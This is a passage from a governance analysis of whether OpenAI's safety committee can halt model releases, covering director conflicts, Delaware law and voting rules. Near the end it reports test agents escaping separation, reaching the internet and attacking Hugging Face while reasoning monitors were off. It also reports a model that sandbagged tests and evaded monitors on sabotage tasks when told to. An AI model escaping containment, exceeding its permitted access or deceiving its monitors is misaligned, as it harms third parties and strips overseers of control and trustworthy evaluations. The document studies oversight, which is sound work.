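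Not For Private Gain lists no commercial tie for Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman. This is only mildly reassuring, because the list covers outside businesses and investments, not directors' fees or shares in the company itself, which would give a member a more direct interest in a release. The California MOU does not limit fees or shareholdings, and OpenAI's breakdown of the company's ownership at closing does not identify any shares directors hold. When the company sells shares to the public, US securities rules will require it to disclose what it pays its directors and how much of its stock they own.

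All three dual members could also lose their seats on the company's board. Not For Private Gain explains that stockholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation still has 26 per cent, removing a director against its wishes would take about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. At closing, the other stockholders could not have reached that level without Microsoft. The threat is therefore remote, and stockholders cannot remove anyone from the Foundation's board.

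The two Foundation-only members also have outside ties. When OpenAI announced Zico Kolter's appointment in August 2024, it described him as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Bosch probably has little at stake in a single OpenAI release. Gray Swan deserves closer attention because AI developers are its natural customers. If Kolter still advises it and OpenAI buys its services, he has a business tie comparable to D'Angelo's. A firm that sells safety testing benefits when developers are cautious, but it may also hesitate to anger a large customer.

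The OpenAI Foundation described Paul Christiano's recusal as applying to his government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The recusal keeps an OpenAI director from influencing the government's assessment of OpenAI or its competitors. It does not restrict his work on the safety committee, so he can vote on every release, but he may know things from his government work that he cannot share with the committee.

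Christiano also worked at OpenAI until 2021, and some former employees own stock in the company. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he owns shares, and neither did he in his personal statement. If he does, he has a direct financial interest in the company even though he is not on its board.

Christiano's opinions about AI do not amount to a conflict. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and managers who wanted to launch might say he had already made up his mind. But Delaware's tests cover a director's interests and relationships, not how seriously he takes a danger, and Christiano has nothing evident to gain personally from a halt.

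### The Foundation's own stake

Replacing the dual directors would not remove the financial interest in the decision, because the Foundation owns a large part of the company. Kolter and Christiano serve a charity that loses wealth when the company's value falls. OpenAI presents this link as a benefit, since a more valuable stake can fund more philanthropic work.

The Foundation held 26 per cent of the company at closing, but new investment may have reduced its share. Not For Private Gain calculated that the share would have fallen to 22.3 per cent if all the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 had bought new shares. The company's latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion, from an $11 billion funding round (Deutscher, 2026).

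Suppose the committee delays a model and the company's value falls by 1 per cent:

- All stockholders together lose 1 per cent of $1.25 trillion, or $12.5 billion.
- With a 26 per cent stake, the Foundation loses $3.25 billion.
- With a 22.3 per cent stake, it loses about $2.8 billion.

In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At that rate, even the smaller loss equals almost three years of spending. But the loss would be on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of the Foundation's wealth is company equity, which it cannot simply hand out as grants. A short delay might also only postpone revenue, and the company's value could then recover.

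A release that goes badly would cost the Foundation money too, so its stake sometimes favours caution. Suppose that releasing the model carries a probability *p* of a disaster that halves the company's value, and that a delay would remove this danger but cost 1 per cent of the company's value. The expected cost of release is *p* × 50 per cent, which equals the cost of delay when *p* is 2 per cent. An owner who cared only about money would therefore release the model at any lower risk.

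That threshold may be far too high for the mission. Most victims of a disaster would not own shares, and the calculation counts harm to them only if it also reduces the company's value. A 1 per cent chance of such a disaster could be unacceptable to a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, even though its investment would gain from taking the risk.

The Foundation's fifteen-year warrant adds a further incentive, because it grants more extra shares the further the share price rises past the tenfold milestone. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would encourage the Foundation to favour speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releases. The incentive is probably weak for any single delay, since a few weeks matter little over fifteen years. It could matter more if the committee were considering slowing development so much that OpenAI might lose its lead.

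Under Delaware's usual tests, the Foundation's stake would not make Kolter or Christiano personally interested, because the charity would bear the loss. It is less clear whether they may consider that loss. The mission-only clause is in the company's charter and applies to the company's board, and neither of them is on that board. The California MOU extends the clause to the actions of safety committee members, but it is unusual for a company's charter to regulate the directors of one of its stockholders.

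As Foundation directors, both must further the mission, which OpenAI says it will do partly through the Foundation's grants. A member could therefore sincerely ask whether losing $3 billion for medical research and other causes outweighs a small risk from a release. The clause was presumably meant to prevent that trade-off, since it excludes stockholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a stockholder. The attorneys general could resolve this by having the Foundation adopt the same rule for its directors.

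### Colleagues and earlier decisions

The dual members could find it hard to halt a release even if they had no money in OpenAI, its customers or its suppliers. They would be telling Altman and Taylor, whom they work with on two boards, that a major product must not launch. Kolter and Christiano would feel some of this pressure because they serve with the same people at the Foundation and may observe the company's meetings, but they do not share responsibility for the company's commercial results.

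When Christiano joined, he wrote that he was encouraged that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were "taking these issues seriously". But he had not yet served with them through a release decision, and people who take a risk seriously can still find it hard to refuse a colleague.

The dual directors' own past decisions create a separate problem. Suppose that in the spring the company's board approves a computing budget and a sales plan that both depend on a new model. In those votes, the dual directors may consider stockholders' interests, and normally must. In the autumn, three of them must decide as committee members whether the model is safe to release. Under the mission-only clause, they must ignore the cost of a halt, although they helped make that cost so high. A halt would also suggest that their earlier plan had been a mistake. Psychologists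 call the tendency to stick with one's own failing plan escalation of commitment, and people can show it even with no money at stake.

Selling shares to the public would give the dual directors more to lose from a halt. Federal securities law can make a company's directors personally liable if its offering documents mislead investors about something important. If those documents described a forthcoming model as central to the company's growth and the committee then halted it, investors might sue. The directors could defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully and reasonably believed the documents were accurate, but they would still have a personal reason to avoid a halt. Kolter and Christiano would not face this liability as company directors.

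Foundation-only members can instead become attached to their own past safety decisions. If the committee approved one model with certain safeguards, halting the next model because the same safeguards are inadequate may imply that the first approval was wrong. Kolter has chaired the committee since September 2024, so he has more past approvals to defend than Christiano does.

The California MOU requires annual training for dual directors, which could prevent honest confusion about their duties. Such confusion is a real danger because those duties change with the subject. The agreement describes the aim as ensuring that directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is accurate for safety issues, but on ordinary commercial questions the company's directors must also weigh stockholders' interests. Useful training would have to teach them to recognise when a commercial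 question has become a safety question, which would require a clear definition of "safety and security".

Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. In its 2026 review, it found no public confirmation that the training had taken place, though it had not expected any. It asked OpenAI to describe occasions when directors' loyalties had conflicted and to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A dual member who is unsure whether the mission-only clause covers a decision needs advice from someone who does not work for the company, which rules out the company's chief compliance officer, who helps give the training.

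## Can the committee's vote stop a release, and can the wider board undo it?

The company's staff control whether a model is released, even if most of the safety committee's members want to stop it. The committee can halt a release only if the company is obliged to comply. That obligation rests on a September 2024 board resolution, the California MOU, and a contract between the Foundation and the company. Only the MOU is public.

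### Where the halting power comes from

OpenAI's announcement of 16 September 2024 gave the committee authority to delay launches "along with the full board". This could mean that either body could delay a launch by itself, or that the committee needed the board's agreement, which would have made it little more than an adviser.

The board had set out the committee's authority a day earlier in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. The MOU quotes only a phrase from it, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes at the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates". A committee can oversee and review launches without the power to stop them, so these words do not establish a veto.

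The California Attorney General's MOU is more explicit. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Those last words matter because OpenAI sets the thresholds itself in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The committee can refuse a release even when the harm falls outside the framework or OpenAI has lowered its safeguards. Fortune (2025) gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms users' mental health, which no threshold in the framework would stop.

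The committee's power to halt training or testing is less clear. The 2024 consent covers "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure named in the MOU is halting a release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during testing, so a power limited to releases would not have prevented it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before adding such safeguards to the framework.

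The board's resolution binds only the Foundation, because one corporation's board cannot give orders to another corporation. The committee's "effective approval right" over the company therefore depends on the contract that paragraph 9 of the MOU requires. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had not even disclosed whether that contract was still in force. The contract also needs to cover the company's subsidiaries, such as OpenAI OpCo LLC, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes responsible for complying with California's AI safety law.

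The MOU gives stronger protection to another contract, the Support and Services Agreement, under which the company must supply the Foundation with staff and technology. Nobody can end that agreement without the Foundation's written consent, and if the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Paragraph 9 gives the committee's approval right neither protection, though the unpublished contract may.

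### What happens if the committee does nothing?

Under an approval right, the company cannot release a model until the committee approves it. If the committee has only a power to halt, the company can release the model unless the committee stops it. So if the committee is divided, short of information or unable to meet in time, the release is blocked under an approval right but can go ahead under a power to halt.

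The MOU is unclear about whether the company must wait for the committee's approval. The words "approval right" suggest that it must. However, the right need only be "effective", and it must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the company did not have to wait for the committee before October 2025, it may not have to now.

An appendix to the Preparedness Framework describes how OpenAI made release decisions in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the chief executive or his delegate, reviews the test results. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and does not have to wait for the panel.

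Under the same appendix, the safety committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, while "the Board may reverse a decision" where necessary. On this description, a model is released unless someone stops it, and the appendix gives that power to the full board, not the committee.

Not For Private Gain points out that the framework predates the recapitalisation and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published seven months after the recapitalisation, still refers readers to that appendix for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. It also says that OpenAI will present material updates to the committee "for oversight", whereas in September 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve its planned safety and security framework.

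Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is some evidence that the committee has a right to approve releases. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had asked for more data "prior to final review" of models. This suggests the committee normally examines major models before launch, but it does not show that the company must wait for the committee's answer.

On the public evidence, OpenAI can probably release a model if the committee does nothing, though the contract could still require the committee's approval. OpenAI could also clarify the rule in its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

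### Counting the committee's votes

The Foundation is a nonstock corporation, meaning it has no shares. Section 141(j) of Delaware's corporation law applies the ordinary rules for boards and committees to nonstock corporations unless their charters provide otherwise. Under section 141(c), a committee's quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is by default a majority of its members, and a majority of those present decides. The board can set a different quorum of at least a third of the members, and it can raise the vote required for a decision but not lower it.

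If these default rules apply and the committee has five members, as OpenAI's announcements suggest, its quorum is three, and a decision takes three votes when all five attend. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would then need a vote from Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman to halt a release. Those three sit on both boards and could clear a release without Kolter or Christiano.

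An abstention has the same effect as a vote against a motion, because a motion needs a majority of the members present, not just of those voting. Suppose Kolter and Christiano oppose a release, two dual directors support it, and the third is unsure and abstains. A motion to halt the release gets two votes out of five and fails, and so does a motion to approve it. The company can then release the model if the committee only has the power to halt releases, but not if releases need the committee's approval.

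Kolter and Christiano therefore need less help under an approval right, because they only have to raise enough doubt to keep one dual director from voting yes. Under a halting power, they would need that director to vote with them against the company's plans.

The table shows what happens if the Foundation-only directors oppose a release and the dual directors support it.

| Who attends | Votes needed | With a halting power | With an approval right |
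|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | Release | Release |
| Both Foundation-only, two dual | 3 | Release | No release |
| One Foundation-only, three dual | 3 | Release | Release |
| Both Foundation-only, one dual | 2 | Halt | No release |
| One Foundation-only, two dual | 2 | Release | Release |
| Three dual | 2 | Release | Release |
| Both Foundation-only, nobody else | No quorum | Release | No release |

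At a meeting of three, Kolter and Christiano can impose a halt by themselves if they both attend. Only three of the ten possible groups of three from the five-member committee include them both. If either missed an urgent meeting, the dual directors would make the decision.

Directors with a conflict of interest often recuse themselves. If the three dual directors did so, the remaining two would be one short of a quorum and could not halt a release. The Foundation's bylaws may let them appoint a substitute from the board, but every other director also sits on the company's board.

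The Foundation's board could solve this by reducing the quorum to two. It could also require four votes to approve a release, which would let Kolter and Christiano block one together at a full meeting. The four-vote rule would help only if the company needed the committee's approval to release a model. If the committee instead had to vote to halt a release, requiring four votes would make halting harder. The unpublished 2024 consent may already contain voting rules like these.

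### The same five people under *Match* and section 144

Section 141(c) determines whether the committee has made a valid decision. *Match* and section 144 concern whether a court should trust a decision about a conflicted deal. A model launch would not normally trigger *Match* or section 144, but a change to the approval contract between the Foundation and the company could.

Suppose the Foundation's board asks the safety committee to approve a weaker contract, and a judge later decides that the three dual directors are not disinterested, because they serve the company on the other side of the deal. *Match* requires every committee member to be independent, so the committee would fail that requirement however it voted. Section 144 requires approval by a majority of the disinterested members. There would be only two, so both would have to approve.

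| Members who approve the weaker contract | Valid vote under section 141(c)? | *Match* | Section 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Kolter, Christiano and one dual director | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Three dual directors and Kolter or Christiano | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Three dual directors | Yes | Fails | Fails |

The passes under section 144 assume that the board determined in advance that all five members were disinterested and that the statute's other conditions were met. The board would find it hard to justify calling three of them disinterested, because they are also directors of the company. A committee of only Kolter and Christiano would avoid this problem if neither has some other disqualifying tie. The Foundation has only two directors without seats on the company's board, which is the minimum committee size under section 144.

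Either of them could therefore deny the weaker contract the protection of section 144 by refusing to approve it, but the dual directors could still approve it under ordinary committee procedure. The contract would then take effect unless someone with the right to sue persuaded a court to set it aside.

### How the Foundation's board could undo a halt

The Foundation's board created the committee. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the board can replace the committee's members, narrow its mandate or dissolve it. The 2024 resolution needed every director's signature because the board acted without a meeting, but a majority can adopt a new resolution at a meeting.

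Six of the board's eleven directors, a majority, do not sit on the safety committee: Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. All six are directors of the company. If the committee voted five to nothing to halt a release, these six could replace its members at the next board meeting. Even if nobody else attended, they would have a quorum, and four votes would be enough.

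If the board split between committee members and everyone else, the motion to change the committee would pass by only one vote. Altman's colleagues might ask him not to vote, because he is the company's chief executive and the launch is his. The vote would then tie five to five, the motion would fail, and the halt would stand. The motion would also fail if Altman voted but one director outside the committee respected its judgement and opposed the change.

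The board might be able to approve the release itself, without changing the committee, if the contract lets the company proceed with the Foundation's approval. If the contract specifically requires the committee's approval, the board would first have to change the committee or agree with the company to amend the contract. The words "along with the full board" in OpenAI's 2024 announcement suggest that the board kept some authority over releases.

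The MOU does little to prevent a reversal. The Foundation owes California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. The 21-day notice rule does not cover these changes, so a day's notice might be enough.

Replacing the committee's members may not require notice to California, because it changes who holds the authority, not the authority itself. The MOU names Kolter as chair at the time of the recapitalisation but does not guarantee him a term. The board could replace him as long as the new chair was a Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware's notice requirement, as Delaware News (2025) describes it, is broad enough to cover a mass removal of the committee's members.

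California could argue that an override breaks the promise that the committee "will continue to have" authority to halt releases. If the board can cancel every halt, the committee can only make recommendations. OpenAI could answer that the duty to give notice of changes implies that the board may make them, and that reversing one decision leaves the committee's general authority unchanged.

California's argument seems stronger if the board overrides the committee on a particular release. A duty to announce changes would mean little if the board could ignore the committee without formally changing the committee's authority. OpenAI has the better case if it gives notice, openly revises the committee's mandate and leaves the committee with a real power to halt releases. Dissolving the committee without a successor would be hard to reconcile with the MOU under either reading.

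### Why the power to fire directors adds little

If the company ignored a halt, the Foundation could in principle dismiss the company's directors. OpenAI says the Foundation can "replace directors at any time". In an ordinary corporate group, this threat would give a parent company considerable leverage.

At OpenAI, dismissing members of the company's board would take a majority of the Foundation's board. If all eleven Foundation directors voted, even a unanimous safety committee would be one vote short. Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves or their fellow directors.

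The power to replace directors adds little because it is useful mainly when the two boards disagree, and they rarely will when the same people hold a majority on both. If most of the dual directors wanted to enforce the halt, they could do so as directors of the company without firing anyone. If they wanted the release to go ahead, they would not vote to dismiss themselves for allowing it. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if the dual directors were loyal primarily to the company.

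The power still has some value if only one or two company directors lead the resistance to a halt, because their colleagues on the Foundation's board could remove them. It would be more useful if the boards shared fewer members, since Foundation directors could then judge the company's conduct without judging their own.

### Controllers who moved against committees

In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the Court of Chancery stopped Conrad Black from abolishing a committee that was inconvenient to him. Black controlled Hollinger International, a newspaper publisher, through a holding company that had about 30 per cent of the publisher's shares but more than 70 per cent of the votes. After an investigation into payments to him and others, Black agreed in November 2003 to support the publisher's efforts to sell itself or its assets. He then secretly negotiated to sell the holding company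 to the Barclay brothers, who wanted the publisher's *Daily Telegraph*.

The publisher's board set up a committee of independent directors to respond to the sale. Black's holding company used its votes to change the publisher's bylaws. The new bylaws dissolved the committee and required the board to act unanimously on important matters, which gave Black a veto.

Vice Chancellor Leo Strine held that Delaware's statute allowed stockholders to dissolve a board committee through a bylaw. He struck down the bylaws anyway, because Black had used them to complete a sale that broke his contract and his duties to the publisher. The ruling applied an old Delaware principle that a step can comply with the statute and still be inequitable. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2005.

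The principle could apply if OpenAI's directors dismissed the committee to protect revenue from a launch, because they would have used a lawful procedure to break the MOU and put the company's interests ahead of the Foundation's mission. But Black left plenty of evidence of bad faith, including secret talks in breach of a written promise. A judge would have far less reason to intervene if OpenAI's directors sincerely believed that the committee had misunderstood the danger.

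*CBS v. National Amusements* (2018) shows how hard it is to get protection from a controlling stockholder before it acts. National Amusements, controlled by Shari Redstone's family, had about 80 per cent of the votes at the broadcaster CBS but only about 10 per cent of its economic value. It wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another company it controlled. A special committee of CBS directors concluded that the merger would be bad for the other stockholders.

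The committee feared that Redstone would replace directors who opposed her. It proposed issuing new voting shares to all stockholders, which would have ended National Amusements' majority. CBS and the committee's members asked the court for a temporary order to stop Redstone from changing the board or the bylaws before the directors could vote on the plan.

Chancellor Andre Bouchard refused to grant CBS an emergency order. He accepted that CBS had a plausible claim, but a controlling shareholder is ordinarily entitled to use its votes to defend its control. CBS had not shown that it needed the order to prevent irreparable harm, because the court could later review whatever National Amusements did and reverse it if necessary.

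National Amusements had already changed the bylaws to obstruct the plan. The two sides settled that September, and new directors replaced six members of the CBS board. CBS and Viacom agreed to merge the next year, after a new committee negotiated the terms. The first committee's refusal delayed the merger but did not prevent it.

A request to stop OpenAI's board from overriding a halt would be stronger in one respect, because nobody can undo a cyberattack that a released model has helped someone carry out, whereas Bouchard could later undo a bylaw or a vote. The applicant would still have to persuade a judge, within days, that the danger was serious and that the override was probably unlawful. If the board acted quickly and in private, the model might be in use before an attorney general knew about the dispute.

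*Hollinger* and *CBS* both involved a stockholder trying to control a company's board. At OpenAI, the threat to the committee comes from the board that created it. Kolter and Christiano would therefore be in a weaker position than the CBS committee, which had the support of most of the board. CBS's directors approved the share plan by eleven votes to three on the day Bouchard ruled, although the plan never took effect.

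### Can the company sign away its power to release a model?

A contract that lets an outside committee veto product launches takes away some of the power that section 141(a) gives the company's board. The company could therefore argue that the committee's approval right is invalid because it is in a contract rather than the charter.

The investment bank Moelis & Company faced this problem. In 2014, just before selling shares to the public, it signed an agreement requiring its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for eighteen categories of decisions, including issuing stock and appointing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank challenged the agreement in 2023.

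Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for the fund in February 2024, holding that the approval rights violated section 141(a). Corporations routinely make commercial contracts that limit their boards, such as loans that restrict further borrowing. Laster thought this agreement was different because its purpose was to govern the corporation, and the board needed permission for almost everything important. The bank could have created similar rights through its charter.

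Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. A corporation may now agree with a current or prospective stockholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only if specified "persons or bodies" approve. The company must receive something in return that its board considers sufficient. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include terms that would be illegal in a charter.

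In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without resolving the dispute over section 141(a). It held that because the bank could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter, the agreement was at most voidable, meaning that a court could cancel it but it was not void from the start. The pension fund had therefore lost its claim by waiting almost nine years to sue.

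*Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) describes the ruling as one of several signs that Delaware's courts and legislature are trying to protect the state's reputation as friendly to business. OpenAI's committee benefits more from the legislature's response, section 122(18), than from the court's ruling. The approval contract dates from the recapitalisation in October 2025 at the earliest, so it is not yet too late to challenge it. Section 122(18) was already in force by then, and it applies to contracts with stockholders, including the Foundation.

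The contract is therefore probably valid. A committee of the Foundation's board fits the words "persons or bodies", or the Foundation could hold the right itself and exercise it through the committee. A right limited to safety and security also leaves the company's board far more freedom than Ken Moelis's eighteen categories left his company's board. The mission-only clause in the company's charter also supports the contract's validity.

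Section 122(18) does not excuse directors from their fiduciary duties when they sign, perform or change such a contract. It also does not stop the two parties from ending the contract by agreement. The same nine people sit on both boards and make up a majority of the Foundation's. A contract that the company cannot escape by itself may offer little protection if those directors decide, on behalf of both sides, to weaken it.

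The Foundation must send the attorney general material amendments "promptly", which might allow it to send them after they take effect. An amendment that weakened the approval right would arguably also change the committee's authority, which would require advance notice. The company might reply that the two obligations are separate, because the committee's authority comes from the Foundation's board and the contract only requires the company to respect it.

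### Would the power survive a public offering?

When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By July it was considering a listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

A public offering would not by itself end the committee's rights. The company would remain the same legal person, bound by the same contracts and charter, and the MOU would stay in force.

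The committee could lose its approval right on the first day of trading if its contract ends when the company goes public. Agreements between a private company and its investors often end automatically at that point, because new stockholders expect simpler governance. The MOU does not expressly require the contract to continue after an offering, but it promises that the committee "will continue to have" authority to halt releases, which implies that the contract should continue. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive.

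The offering should make the answer public. US securities rules require a company to file its charter and important contracts, usually including those with major stockholders, with its offering documents. OpenAI would have to publish these at least fifteen days before it began marketing the shares. Investors and the attorneys general could then check whether the company must wait for the committee's approval, what counts as a safety issue and how either side can end the agreement. The Foundation's 2024 resolution might remain private because it belongs to the Foundation, not the company.

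Publication could also strengthen the committee's legal position. People who bought shares after reading that a safety committee could stop a launch would struggle to argue that a halt had surprised them. But they could still sell, and a falling share price would put pressure on the directors who could reverse the halt.

The MOU also does not stop the Foundation's board from giving up its Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. If investors wanted simpler voting rights before an offering, the nine directors who sit on both boards would have enough votes to agree. The Foundation would probably have to give California 21 days' notice, because control of the company would change.

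The MOU does not expressly make the committee's power to halt releases depend on the Class N shares. But the 2024 resolution covers the Foundation's "controlled affiliates", and the company might no longer be one if the Foundation held only about a quarter of its shares and had no special right to choose directors. The company could then argue that the committee had lost its authority, even though nobody had voted to remove it. Losing the Class N shares would also be hard to reverse, because stock exchange rules generally prevent a listed company from issuing new shares with special voting rights that weaken existing stockholders' votes.

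## Has the committee had the information and the will to refuse?

OpenAI does not publish the safety committee's decisions, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. In November 2025, days after the recapitalisation, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

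Kolter gave more detail under oath on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of illegally abandoning its nonprofit origins. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also held models up on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

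### Requests and refusals

A committee halts a release when it stops managers from launching a model they want to launch. In the milder case Kolter described, the committee asked for a delay and managers agreed. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting live from the trial, wrote that the committee had "formally delayed" releases, but they quote Kolter describing only a request.

Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority so fully that they treat a request as an order, or because the delays did too little harm to be worth an argument. *Lynch* showed that a few easy refusals are a poor guide to how directors behave under pressure.

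Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" with its promise that the committee can halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. That rating seems generous, because the testimony is consistent with a power to halt releases but does not prove it. Managers can also agree to requests from a body that has no power over them.

The coalition also noted that it did not know when or why the committee had used its authority. The dates matter because OpenAI had no separate commercial board until October 2025. If both formal requests came before then, they are evidence that the committee could question management, but not that directors who also sit on the commercial board would.

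### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the separate problem of whether warnings reach the committee at all. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and gained access to the internet. Around 700 of them joined a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code.

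OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments communicating with one another, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
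- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber tests three days later.
- After the attack, about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

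OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but does not seem to have said what the committee knew beforehand. After OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, Not For Private Gain still could not tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or played any part in the decisions to carry on.

If staff told the committee in May or June, its members misjudged a serious warning, and a plaintiff bringing an oversight claim would want to know why. If they didn't, the committee's briefings failed. Staff probably didn't tell the committee, because people who thought the tests could safely continue had little reason to alert a group of part-time directors. A committee can ask management to report every serious incident, but somebody must first recognise that an incident is serious.

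Overseeing the investigation gives the members a chance to correct this. It is also awkward for them, because a thorough investigation would have to examine whether their own arrangements for hearing about danger were good enough.

### Who decided on Astra?

On 7 August, two and a half weeks after admitting its models' part in the attack, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

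By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. The company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back one large training run for longer. It now believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

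Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Both announcements use "we" for every decision and mention neither the safety committee nor the Foundation. The committee may have reviewed and approved Astra, or asked for some of the August delays, but OpenAI did not say so.

The committee had a reasonable case for approving the release. In tests of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model.

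The committee also had a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Two months earlier, a test had turned into an attack on another company, partly because monitoring failed.

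Astra was therefore the kind of release for which the committee has authority to go beyond OpenAI's own framework. Not For Private Gain also complained that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards. Improvised safeguards leave more to judgement, and the committee is supposed to exercise some of that judgement.

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, six days after the release. If the committee had four members and followed Delaware's default voting rules, a halt would have needed three votes at a full meeting, so Kolter would have had to persuade two of the three dual directors.

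On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) said OpenAI had "chosen" not to release the model.

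These accounts say who raised the concern and who explained the decision, but not who made it. OpenAI's published procedure leaves release decisions to the chief executive or his delegate, so an executive most likely agreed with the researchers before the committee had to vote. The committee could still have been involved privately.

| Decision | Who is known to have taken part | The committee's known part |
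|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | The committee and management | Formally requested both |
| Continuing the cyber tests, June and July 2026 | Staff responding to suspicious activity | None before the attack, then oversight of the investigation |
| Slowing Astra, August 2026 | The company, which also told the White House | None known |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | The company | None known |
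| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | Researchers, who raised concerns, and the head of safety systems, who explained the decision | None known |

### Where the committee gets its information

Management briefs the committee before major releases on safety evaluations run by company employees. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. They test models, build safeguards, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems. They have far more expertise than any board committee could employ, and the September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that their concerns can stop a launch. But they report to the executives whose launches the committee is supposed to check.

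Kolter can partly get around this by observing the company's board and committee meetings. O'Brien reported that Kolter also has access to the information the company's board receives about AI safety decisions. This makes it difficult for managers to give the committee a rosier account of a model than they give the board. It does not help when managers never take a problem to the board, as may have happened with the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

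The dual directors, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, have a stronger right to information than Kolter, who is an observer. Delaware law lets directors inspect a corporation's books and records for purposes related to their role, whereas an observer has only the access that an agreement gives him. This is an advantage of the overlap, but the directors would need to know what to ask for, and the committee's two AI researchers are the members who lack this right.

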